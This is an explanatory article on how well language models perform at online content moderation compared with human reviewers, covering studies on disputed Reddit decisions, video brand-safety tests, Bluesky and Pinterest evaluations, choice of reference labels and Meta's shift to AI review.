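Are disputed comments harder to judge, or did one moderator just make a slip? To find out, Alipour and colleagues measured how much the text of each comment helps a model predict the final action. The measure is pointwise V-information (PVI), which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced for finding difficult examples in a dataset. The V stands for the family of models that does the predicting. For a comment x with final action y,

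PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the final action after reading the comment, and p(y) is the probability it would have without reading anything. The result is in bits. For this test the researchers used a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, with 250 disputed and 250 undisputed cases ending each way from every community, so p(y) is about 0.5. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the action that the moderators finally took, PVI is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.68. If it gives 0.1, PVI is about −2.3, and the text has misled the model.

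The lowest score among the published examples is −2.887, for a removed comment that ended "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". That score implies that the model gave removal a 7% probability. Most people would probably also have guessed from the text alone that the comment would stay up. The removal may have been a mistake, or something in the thread or the user's history may have justified it.

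PVI cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ethayarajh and colleagues define difficulty relative to a particular model and dataset. They give the example of encryption, which preserves all the information in a sentence but makes the task harder for a model that cannot decrypt it. They also found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in well-known datasets were mislabeled. Alipour and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and gave it only the comment. They trained it on four-fifths of the sample at a time and tested it on the rest.

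Comments that human moderators disagreed about scored lower than undisputed comments handled only by humans. Comments in disputes involving a bot scored higher than those undisputed comments, so the ones that moderators restored after a bot removed them were, if anything, unusually clear. A platform that sent every override to its most experienced moderators would give them many easy cases.

The undisputed cases involving bots were about as hard to predict as the disputes among people. Some bots remove comments because the account is new or has a poor reputation score, which the comment's text doesn't show. Filter errors that no one checked could also make these cases hard to predict.

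### Six language models on the same cases

The researchers then gave six language models each comment with its community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They scored the answers with macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a model's removals that were correct with the share of true removals it found. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent one for approvals, so a model must handle both well to score highly. When approvals and removals are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 and approving everything scores about 0.33.

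| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Llama 70B scored 0.59 on cases where people had corrected bots, nearly as high as its 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. It scored 0.51, about the level of chance, on cases where people had disagreed among themselves. All six models show the same pattern.

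None of the scores is good, however. Even on decisions that no moderator disputed, the best model scored only 0.61, too low to be useful as an unsupervised moderator, so disputes alone don't explain the low scores. Prompt wording also affected the results. Across eleven versions of the prompt, Qwen 7B's score had a standard deviation of about 0.07, close to the gap between Llama 70B's scores on the two kinds of dispute.

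In a further analysis of the disputed cases, Llama 70B more often matched a moderator's action when the text was clear. An increase of two standard deviations in PVI raised the odds of a match by about 65%, while the same increase in a moderator's experience raised them by 13%.

### Whether better models would help

Alipour and colleagues argue from these results that disputed cases are intrinsically difficult and that more capable models may not be enough. In the published abstract, they go further and call work on improving the models "unpromising".

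Newer evidence gives the claim some support. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong et al., 2026) tested whether models could identify which rule, if any, a Reddit comment had broken, using 13,371 violations from 1,989 communities. Half the comments in the test broke no rule, so always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2, a later and larger model than GPT-5 Mini, scored 55% with its reasoning set to high when given the comment and the rules, and about 58% when also given the thread, the original post and other context.

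That test is harder in one respect, because the model has to name the exact rule. In one example, a user told another "You must work for Dell" and insulted the businessman. The moderator had applied a rule against calling opponents paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users and got no credit, though a moderator might reasonably have chosen it too. The test cases were ordinary violations rather than known disputes, so the low score again suggests that the models struggle with much more than contested cases.

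Showing a model past decisions can improve its answers. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this on Jev and Laya, two models that read a policy and choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They gave each model the five most similar earlier decisions from the same community, without changing the list. Jev generally got better at choosing the exact rule, but Laya did not improve consistently. At least some of the difficulty therefore came from missing information about how a community applies its rules, and a low PVI would not have shown this.

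When moderators disagree with each other, the reference label is one side of the dispute. If one volunteer removes a comment and another restores it, the label is the last action, so the first volunteer's decision counts as wrong. A model that also chose removal would be marked wrong too, however good its reasons. Alipour and colleagues did not ask new moderators to judge the comments under the same conditions as the models, so nobody knows whether a person would have scored above 0.51.

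Evidence from outside moderation suggests that a person would struggle too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how 13 models and three people labeled texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with the people more often on texts where the people disagreed with one another. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the people and between the people and the models.

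A stronger model shown only a comment and the rules would therefore probably still do poorly at predicting which of two disagreeing volunteers acted last. Calling anything beyond that task unpromising would be too strong, because none of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and both precedents and clearer rules improved results without a change of model. Alipour and colleagues prefer to send ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones, which may be a better use of a team's time even if the models improve.

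### Communities that publish their logs

All 24 communities had chosen to make their logs public, and many were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The researchers also required at least 250 disputed cases ending in approval and 250 ending in removal from each community. This excluded communities where moderators rarely disagree, so the rate of disputes could be much lower elsewhere, such as in a quiet gardening forum. The share of actions taken by bots also varies. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that bots took 24.3% of 36,514 logged actions, compared with 44.1% here, but it also counted actions other than approvals and removals.

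Repeating the work on newer Reddit logs may become harder. The Next Web reports that Reddit is gradually restricting new requests for access to its public data interface and moving outside tools onto its own developer platform. Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion communities, is at least one other source. *Asking for It*, a study of how to match comments to the rules they break, built a dataset from Lemmy's public moderation logs.

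## Testing language models against human reviewers

The six models may have scored poorly on Reddit's disputed comments because they were weak, or because no person or model could have done better. Finding out which requires giving people and models the same task and scoring both against correct answers supplied by someone else.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose the gardening community wants to know whether a language model could do some of its volunteers' reviewing. It picks 2,000 past posts, and both the volunteers and the model judge every one.

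The model and the volunteer moderators need the same policy, including any guidance that the volunteers keep in a private document. If threats between old friends don't count as credible under that guidance, and the model has only the public rule, the test compares two policies. Both also need the same thread, images and account history. The volunteers must finish their reviews before they see any of the model's answers.

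The community should get its reference labels from experienced moderators who have seen neither the model's answers nor the volunteers'. If the volunteers' own decisions were used as the labels, the volunteers would score 100% by definition, and the model would be marked wrong whenever it was right and a volunteer was wrong.

Precision and recall describe the errors better than accuracy does. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, so over-removal lowers it. Recall is the share of violating posts that a reviewer or model flags, so under-removal lowers it. F1, the basis of the Reddit scores, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The community should report precision and recall separately for each rule and each language. If 5% of its posts are in Polish, a model that gets every Polish post wrong can still be 95% accurate overall.

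How accurate a model's flags appear also depends on the share of violations in the test set. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates how often its users see violating content. They calculate that if one view in 1,000 goes to such content and a model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its flags would be false. If half of the posts in a test set broke the rules, almost all of the same model's flags would be correct.

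A single run also can't show how much a model's verdicts vary from run to run. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments a second time, its verdict changed on 2.4% of them.

### Six models and professional reviewers on 1,500 videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on brand safety, meaning whether advertisers would want their adverts beside a video. A video can be unsuitable for advertisers and still comply with the platform's policy. All four researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company, and so have a commercial interest in the results of such comparisons.

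The test used 1,500 videos, 500 from each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must legally avoid. The videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and 34.5% were in English. According to the final labels, 823 were risky.

The reviewers watched at most the first minute of each video. The models received the same minute, along with the title, thumbnail and a transcript. Gemini received the footage as video, while GPT and Llama received still frames. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol. In the drugs category, for example, a single "yes" classified a video as risky.

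| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

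The best models reached an F1 of 0.91, against 0.98 for people. Flagging every video would have scored about 0.71, because more than half of the videos were risky.

Models with similar F1 scores made very different errors. The published figures for each category imply that GPT-4o missed roughly 140 risky videos and wrongly flagged about 50 safe ones, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 20 and wrongly flagged about 150. Most of GPT-4o's misses were in the violence category, where its recall was only 0.64. In that category, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.77 from text alone and 0.76 with still frames, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.79 to 0.91 when it had the video.

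Those 150 false alarms were about 23% of the safe videos. On a platform where 1% of videos were risky, the same rate would produce about 2,250 false alarms in every 10,000 videos, along with 98 correct flags. The reviewers' rate, about 2%, would produce roughly 190 false alarms. Both false-alarm estimates may be too high, since the safe videos in the test came from the risk categories and were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

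The reviewers cost about 65 cents a video, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost less than two cents. Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter, with people checking its results. If people had checked only the videos Flash-Lite flagged, they would have reviewed about 900 of these videos and missed about 40 risky ones, and the model and reviewers together would have cost around $610. A platform with a smaller share of risky videos could save much more.

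The models' published failures include some odd associations. All six models put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama also put a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer" there, and the Gemini models classified an adult video about sex toys as children's content. None of the six recognised that a person in a furry costume was telling a children's story. Human reviewers also made mistakes. One did not classify a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as violent, although all six models did. A senior reviewer corrected the label.

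The human score of 0.98 also comes from that kind of correction. A senior colleague checked a sample of finished reviews, and the score reflects how often the colleague upheld them. The models, however, were scored against the same reviewers' labels. On any video outside the checked sample, a model that was right where the reviewer was wrong would have been marked wrong. The measured gap between people and the best models is therefore probably too large, but measuring it properly would require a second, independent set of professional labels.

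### Newer models at Pinterest and on Bluesky

Early tests of language models in moderation mostly used text. In Levi and colleagues' summary, *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) found that language models beat older toxicity classifiers, while *LLM-Mod* (Kolla and colleagues, 2024) found that the models had trouble with complex reasoning about Reddit's rules. Newer models can process images, video and a platform's whole policy, and companies now use them in production.

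Pinterest has used language models daily for more than a year to estimate how often users see violating content. Dobi and colleagues, who work there, report comparable quality to human review at less than a tenth of the cost and in about a fifteenth of the time. Before Pinterest relies on a model for a given policy, its results must stay close to the majority vote of three people. This tests the overall estimate, however, and a model can estimate the total well while misjudging many individual posts if its errors roughly cancel out.

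Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and several open models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's categories, with an agreement of 0.81 (kappa), and a third settled their disagreements. No professional moderators took part, so the study shows how well the models match careful human labellers, but not whether a trained moderator would match those labellers better.

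For the 1,000 posts that the researchers drew at random, the published precision and recall imply these counts:

| | Unsafe posts found, out of 24 | Safe posts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own service | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the best model nearly triples the F1 of Bluesky's service, but this may overstate the model's advantage. They describe the sample as having 27 unsafe posts, not 24, and say Bluesky's service labelled six posts, not three. The service's precision was 1.00, so finding six of 27 would give it an F1 of 0.36, and Gemini's 0.60 would be less than double that. With so few unsafe posts, the difference between finding 16 and finding 14 could easily be luck.

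All four models in the table scored much higher, at 0.92, on another 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, but treating every one of those posts as unsafe would have scored 0.91.

### A correct verdict for the wrong reason

None of these scores shows whether a model applied the right part of a policy. Suppose a policy forbids posts that express an intention to cause harm or explain how to cause it. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" arguably violates the first part but contains no instructions. A model that decides the question violates both parts still reaches the right verdict. Its mistake matters when the two parts carry different penalties, or when a community drops one of them.

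In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested for this mistake by giving GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models three rules, one at a time. The wording rule forbade explicit, severe or repeated offensive language; the intent rule forbade endorsing or encouraging harm; and the instructions rule forbade practical guidance or details that a reader could copy.

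Existing datasets had no separate labels for these rules, so the researchers built a method called DECO (Diagnostic Evaluation of Content). GPT-4.1, which was not given the rules, scored each post from 0 to 10 on six features, including how harmful the theme was, how far the writer approved of the act, and how far the writer criticised it or reported it neutrally. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a post breaks the intent rule if harmful theme and approval both score above 3, and approval exceeds criticism or neutrality by more than 2.

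Posts that break one rule but not another are the most revealing. A model passes only if it answers correctly under both rules. A model that guessed at random would pass a quarter of the time, and one that always gave the same answer under both rules would never pass.

On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, GPT-5.2 matched the original safe-or-unsafe labels 91% of the time. But when the intent and instructions rules required different answers, it got both right only 17% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2's best result for this pair of rules across the four datasets was 53%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, labeled the question about killing someone as containing instructions. It also applied the instructions rule to a question about which piracy websites to avoid.

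A model also produced the labels, so they may contain errors. Five people checked 200 posts, and their majority agreed with DECO on 82% of labels for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time on wording and intent, so some of the apparent failures are probably arguable cases. But label errors could hardly explain a pass rate of 17%. Zhang and colleagues compared the people's answers one rule at a time, so the paired test has no human score.

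### Written rules and flexible enforcement

*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem through legal theory. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, from standards, which leave more judgement to whoever applies them. A speed limit of 50 mph is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Keydar and colleagues argue that Facebook's hate speech policy became steadily more rule-like, at least until 2025, while its enforcement moved towards AI systems that behave as if they were applying standards. By May 2025, Meta was reporting that language models outperformed people in some policy areas.

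They describe such models as working through "rules by the millions", vast numbers of tiny, context-specific rules that nobody wrote and regulators cannot easily inspect.

Suppose the gardening community forbids any mention of where a member lives. A volunteer who applies the rule literally would remove the post "Martin's house on Mill Lane has the best roses in town". A model might keep it up because it seems friendly and harmless. Many people would prefer the model's decision, but it violates the policy, and members can no longer tell from the rule whether their posts will be removed.

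Keydar and colleagues did not run an experiment. Their example of a moderation prompt, from an online tutorial, asks about hate speech without defining it, so the model must use judgement. More detailed prompts do constrain models. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to a list of category definitions, the share of posts the models flagged roughly halved.

The DECO results suggest that detailed instructions have limited benefit, since models confused conditions that separate prompts had stated plainly. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Turk (2026) also argue that a policy in a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. A pattern filter may still enforce a community's strict rules, such as a ban on posting phone numbers, more predictably than a language model.

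### Missing context

Seeing the thread around a comment has so far helped models surprisingly little, even though it might show whether "Shame if something happened to it", written under a photograph of a neighbour's fence, is a threat or a joke between friends. When Kachwala and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the thread in addition to a Reddit comment and its community's rules, the model's accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points. Adding the original post, labels for the participants and images raised it by about 1.4 more.

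The model may have needed information about each community that wasn't in the thread. Given all the context, it scored 69% on rules about civility and 63% on rules about self-promotion, which mean much the same in every community. It scored only 43% on rules against low-effort posts and 44% on rules about relevance, both below the 50% baseline.

Context can also make a model's errors worse. Haiku's labels for news comments showed toxicity rising as replies got deeper, while the human raters' labels showed a slight decline. Yue and Vance found that, among replies, showing Haiku the comment above widened the gap between these trends from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. The raters had not seen the comment above, however, so they and Haiku had different information in the second comparison.

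### Slurs and implied hostility

Linguists call a slur reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it with pride or affection. "Morning, bitches, who has spare seedlings?" is probably a greeting among friends, while "Tell that bitch to keep off my plot" is an insult. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing an anti-gay slur, the n-word or "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

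Kappa between the systems and the majority of these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for "bitch". For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict, and the highest kappa was only 0.04. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved F1 for four systems and reduced it for two. Google's ShieldGemma, one of the four, became more lenient towards reclaimed uses but also, to a lesser degree, towards derogatory ones.

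These systems were old or small by 2026 standards. The comparison was also not entirely fair, because the annotators judged each post assuming that its writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a description of the task. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* describes experiments with simulated posts that differed in the slur used and the user's demographics. The larger models' judgements came close to those of 1,854 people, although demographic and lexical biases remained. Information about the writer may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, but the studies also used different models and posts.

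Quotation is another difficulty. In a comment such as "He leaned over the fence and called me a bitch. Can someone ban him?", the victim is reporting abuse, and a moderator who removed the comment would silence them. Zhang and colleagues found that models often flagged quoted, joking or incidental language even though the wording rule allowed brief mentions. On a set of news comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations of this rule but classified only 63% of all comments correctly, so most of its errors were false alarms. The figures don't separate quotations from other mild uses.

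Hostility without offensive words tends to produce the opposite error. A comment such as "Funny how the global bankers end up with every allotment" may repeat an antisemitic trope. Keydar and colleagues suggest that language models can recognise such coded references even when the policy doesn't list them, but measured detection rates vary widely. On the same news comments, GPT-5.2 found 33% of those that DECO labelled as harmful in intent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25%. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, they found 90% and 80%. Neither set consisted only of coded hostility, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from indirect language.

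### Languages and dialects

The sentence "Martin, mere tomatoes phir touch kiye to maar dungi" mixes Hindi and English in Latin script. It warns Martin not to touch the tomatoes again, and the last two words could be a threat of anything from a slap to a killing. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language posts. It also describes AfriHate, a collection of hate speech and abuse data that native speakers labelled in 15 African languages. Model performance depended heavily on the language.

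*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites similar problems in Bangla, Turkish and Marathi. Levi and colleagues also noticed poorer results outside English but did not publish scores by language, even though nearly two-thirds of their videos were not in English. A platform could not tell from their overall F1 whether a model was good enough for its Arabic or Japanese users.

The dialect of English a post is written in can also affect decisions. "He be stealing my tomatoes" is ordinary African American English for "He is always stealing my tomatoes". *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes an audit in which several models rated sentences in African American English as more toxic than the same sentences in Standard American English. A platform can check its own model by having fluent speakers rewrite a sample of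 posts in the other dialect and counting how many decisions change.

### Prompt wording and choice of model

A policy might tolerate a rude post such as "Your compost smells better than your opinions." A model given only a short definition of "rude" may well flag it, but may not if the prompt also includes the policy's exceptions. In the Bluesky test, detailed rules improved F1 by up to 25%. Among the open models that Alipour and colleagues tried on Reddit comments, the larger ones were less sensitive to the prompt's wording, so a platform that chooses a small model to save money should test more versions of its prompt.

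Models can make different decisions when given the same prompt. When Yue and Vance asked several models the same toxicity question, Haiku flagged 22% of news comments, the larger Sonnet 27%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 57%. All seven models in the study shared Haiku's bias against the word "you", so a platform that checked one of them against another could mistake a shared bias for evidence that a decision was correct.

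A model built for safety work can perform worse than a general-purpose one. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect unsafe prompts and AI answers, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts when using its own categories and 0.24 when using Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general-purpose model on which it is based, scored 0.44.

Models can also disagree because a policy supports more than one reading. Gemma 4 labelled a crude sexual insult to Christ and the reader as intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it as rude. Two of the researchers judged which decision was better in each disagreement between these models, but their kappa was only 0.27. When one model had labelled a post as rude and the other as safe, the researchers agreed only 40% of the time.

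## Deciding who was right

Suppose two trained reviewers judge the same posts separately and agree on 85% of them, and an AI system agrees with one of those reviewers on 83%. The AI disagrees with that reviewer on 17% of the posts, but the other reviewer disagrees on 15%, so the AI falls 2 points short of a second human reviewer.

With some strong assumptions, the two agreement rates also give a rough idea of how often the AI was right. Suppose every post has one correct answer, the two reviewers are equally accurate, and everyone's mistakes fall at random. If each reviewer is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

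a² + (1 − a)² = 0.85

and a is about 0.918. If the AI is right with probability b, then

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.83

and b is about 0.894. The AI would be wrong on about 11% of posts, and it would be right in 43% of its disagreements with a reviewer.

Real mistakes aren't random, though. Reviewers may share a misreading of a rule, and an AI trained on their decisions may copy it, so both could be less accurate than this calculation suggests. Agreement rates alone can't show who was right, so someone has to supply a reference label.

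### Five possible reference labels

| Reference label | What it measures | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The last action taken | What finally happened to the post | The last person to act may simply have been more senior or more stubborn |
| A majority of reviewers | How most trained people apply the policy | A shared misunderstanding wins the vote |
| A senior expert | How a specialist applies the policy, usually with more time | One person's habits become the standard |
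| The policy's author | What the rule was meant to achieve | The intention may never have reached the written text |
| The affected community | How the people a post concerns understand it | They may be judging harm rather than the policy, and may disagree among themselves |

These standards could lead to different verdicts on the tomato post. Suppose a volunteer removed it and nobody objected, so the last action is a removal. Three reviewers who read the whole thread vote two to one to keep it. A senior moderator would remove it for mentioning the house. The member who wrote the rule about addresses wanted to stop people publishing them, and wasn't thinking of a house that everyone on the street already knows. Martin, who is the closest to an affected community in this case, thinks the post is funny.

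A majority vote is popular because it removes random mistakes. If three reviewers were each right 91.8% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The gain is much smaller if two of them learned the rule from the same mistaken trainer. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) describes Facebook using a separate panel of three reviewers to check its moderators' initial decisions.

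Experts usually have better training and more time. Huang cites an OpenAI comparison in which language models labelled content about as accurately as lightly trained moderators, while well-trained experts did better than both. But if a platform takes its experts' decisions as the correct answers, it cannot detect their mistakes.

A moderation decision that follows the written policy may still be overturned on review. Facebook once removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of the company's decisions, found that the removal followed the written rules but overturned it because it conflicted with Facebook's stated values and with international human rights law. Whether the moderator was right therefore depends on whether the reference label is based on the written policy or on the Board's decision.

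A platform should therefore choose its reference label based on what it wants to know. The policy's text is a fair standard for checking whether reviewers or an AI follow instructions, but to find out whether those instructions are good, the platform has to ask someone who isn't bound by them.

### Asking for an opinion or a ruling

People also label the same post differently depending on whether they are asked for an opinion ("Do you find this hateful?") or a ruling ("Does this break our hate speech rule?"). *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of labelling descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive labels record what different people believe, while prescriptive labels apply one belief written down in guidelines.

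To show the difference, researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

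Asking people to apply criteria did not reduce disagreement when the criteria were only a short definition. Röttger and colleagues think these people fell back on their own opinions, since they tended to disagree about the same tweets as the first group. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. A platform whose reviewers agree on only 73% of posts may therefore have adequate reviewers but a policy that is too short.

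The experiment used one set of guidelines and 200 tweets, and agreement could rise less on harder or more varied posts. High agreement also shows only that people read the guidelines the same way, and the rule they are all applying could still be a bad one.

Disagreement among descriptive labels may reflect a real difference of belief, while disagreement among prescriptive labels means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the platform can address either problem. An AI that follows a policy will differ from people who were giving their opinions, and a test that uses those opinions as reference labels will count the differences as errors. This may explain part of the gap Barnoy found between AOL's users and its professionals, because the users gave their own views.

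Knowing which rule each reviewer had in mind would help. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 paper on annotation methods, observes that annotators seldom record this, so the link between a label and the guideline behind it is lost. If reviewers recorded the rule, a platform could distinguish a reviewer who misread the threat rule from one who was applying the rule about addresses.

### Minorities who lose every vote

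Suppose ten people label every post in a training set. The same three always object to a certain kind of joke about their religion, and the other seven always accept it. A majority vote marks these jokes as acceptable, and a classifier trained on the result learns to classify them as harmless. If the three objections had come from different people each time, they might have been mistakes that were right to ignore, but the final labels would have been the same.

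*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 result that shows how much majority labels can overstate a classifier's performance. The measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Performance on a toxicity task was 0.95 by the usual method, but fell to 0.73 when the scoring properly counted the labels of annotators outside the majority. On average, over a third of annotators disagreed with a verdict of "toxic", even after accounting for noise in the labels.

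One approach is to choose openly whose views should count. A system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the system then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws annotators who fit the description and predicts how each would vote. It repeats this many times and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

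Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries to decide which comments were toxic. The moderators' juries gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much, as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. Using the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. That is a large effect for a platform with a fixed policy, and most people who build classifiers never knowingly choose who is on the jury.

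The new classifications weren't necessarily better. The moderators chose whom the jurors would represent, and other moderators might have chosen differently. The jurors' votes were also predictions, which differed from individuals' actual ratings by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that predicted one aggregate rating.

Detailed guidelines would remove much of this disagreement from the data. The three people who object to the jokes would still object, but they would label them acceptable if the guidelines clearly allowed them. Their dispute would then be with whoever wrote the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues warn that the process of writing guidelines can also disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. A platform's reviewers could therefore agree closely even if marginalised people had no say in the guidelines.

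### Looking again at disputed posts

Students in a Stanford University course on trust and safety found that their own reference labels were less reliable than they had assumed. The course required them to build moderation bots, and many groups used language models. Grossman, Mensah and Stamos interviewed 16 of the 161 students who took the course in 2024 and reported the results in *PS: Political Science & Politics*. When a model disagreed with the students' label, closer analysis often supported the model's answer. One student recalled that "the model was also right" even when its response differed from their label.

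Given the word "also", the students may have discovered in some of these cases that both answers were defensible, rather than that they had made a mistake. Grossman and colleagues don't report how often either happened. The students were not professional moderators, and those who agreed to an interview may have had more to say about their projects than the others.

A convenient label can mislead. In one project, students built a bot to detect "pig-butchering", a scam in which someone befriends a victim for weeks or months before asking for ever larger "investments". They labelled a text as a scam if it came from a Reddit community about scams, and as innocent if it came from one about investing. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about 90% of the texts it flagged but found only 58% of the texts labelled as scams. Much of a pig-butchering conversation reads like a chat between friends, so some of the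 texts it missed may have been ones that no human moderator could have recognized as scams either.

Rechecking only the disagreements also favours the model. If the students' labels are the starting point, every post on which the model agreed with them already counts as correct, so changing disputed labels can only raise its score. Posts that the students and the model both got wrong are never rechecked, and there could be many of these if both made the same kinds of mistake. A fairer check would include a sample of the agreed posts and hide which label came from the AI.

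### Meta's claim to beat human reviewers

Meta is using a comparison of this kind to justify replacing much of its human review. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years, once they had consistently performed better than its existing methods. It would rely less on outside vendors for moderation, but people would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

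In June, the *Financial Times* reported that large language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta wants AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Other summaries of the same report disagree about when the models replaced the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says this happened in 2025, before the March announcement, while the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 says it happened in 2026.

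Meta says the change improves quality. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that in the latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

Both figures are relative, and Meta has not published the underlying numbers. A 13% reduction could mean an error rate fell from 5% to 4.35%, or from 20% to 17.4%. It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. The phrase "when enforcing against violating content" suggests wrongful removals, but it could also cover choosing the wrong rule or penalty.

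Meta also has not disclosed which reference label it used for the 13% figure. The closest it comes is saying that, before deployment, it compares an AI system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If those reviewers supplied the correct answers, the "humans" the AI outperformed were presumably other people, perhaps contractors working quickly through a queue. Outperforming them would be a useful result, but it would not show that the AI matched Meta's most experienced reviewers.

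heise online reports that the models' training data included reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If the reference labels came from the same reviewers, or from others with the same training, a model would score well partly by reproducing their habits. An ordinary moderator who read the policy differently would score lower, even if that reading was correct.

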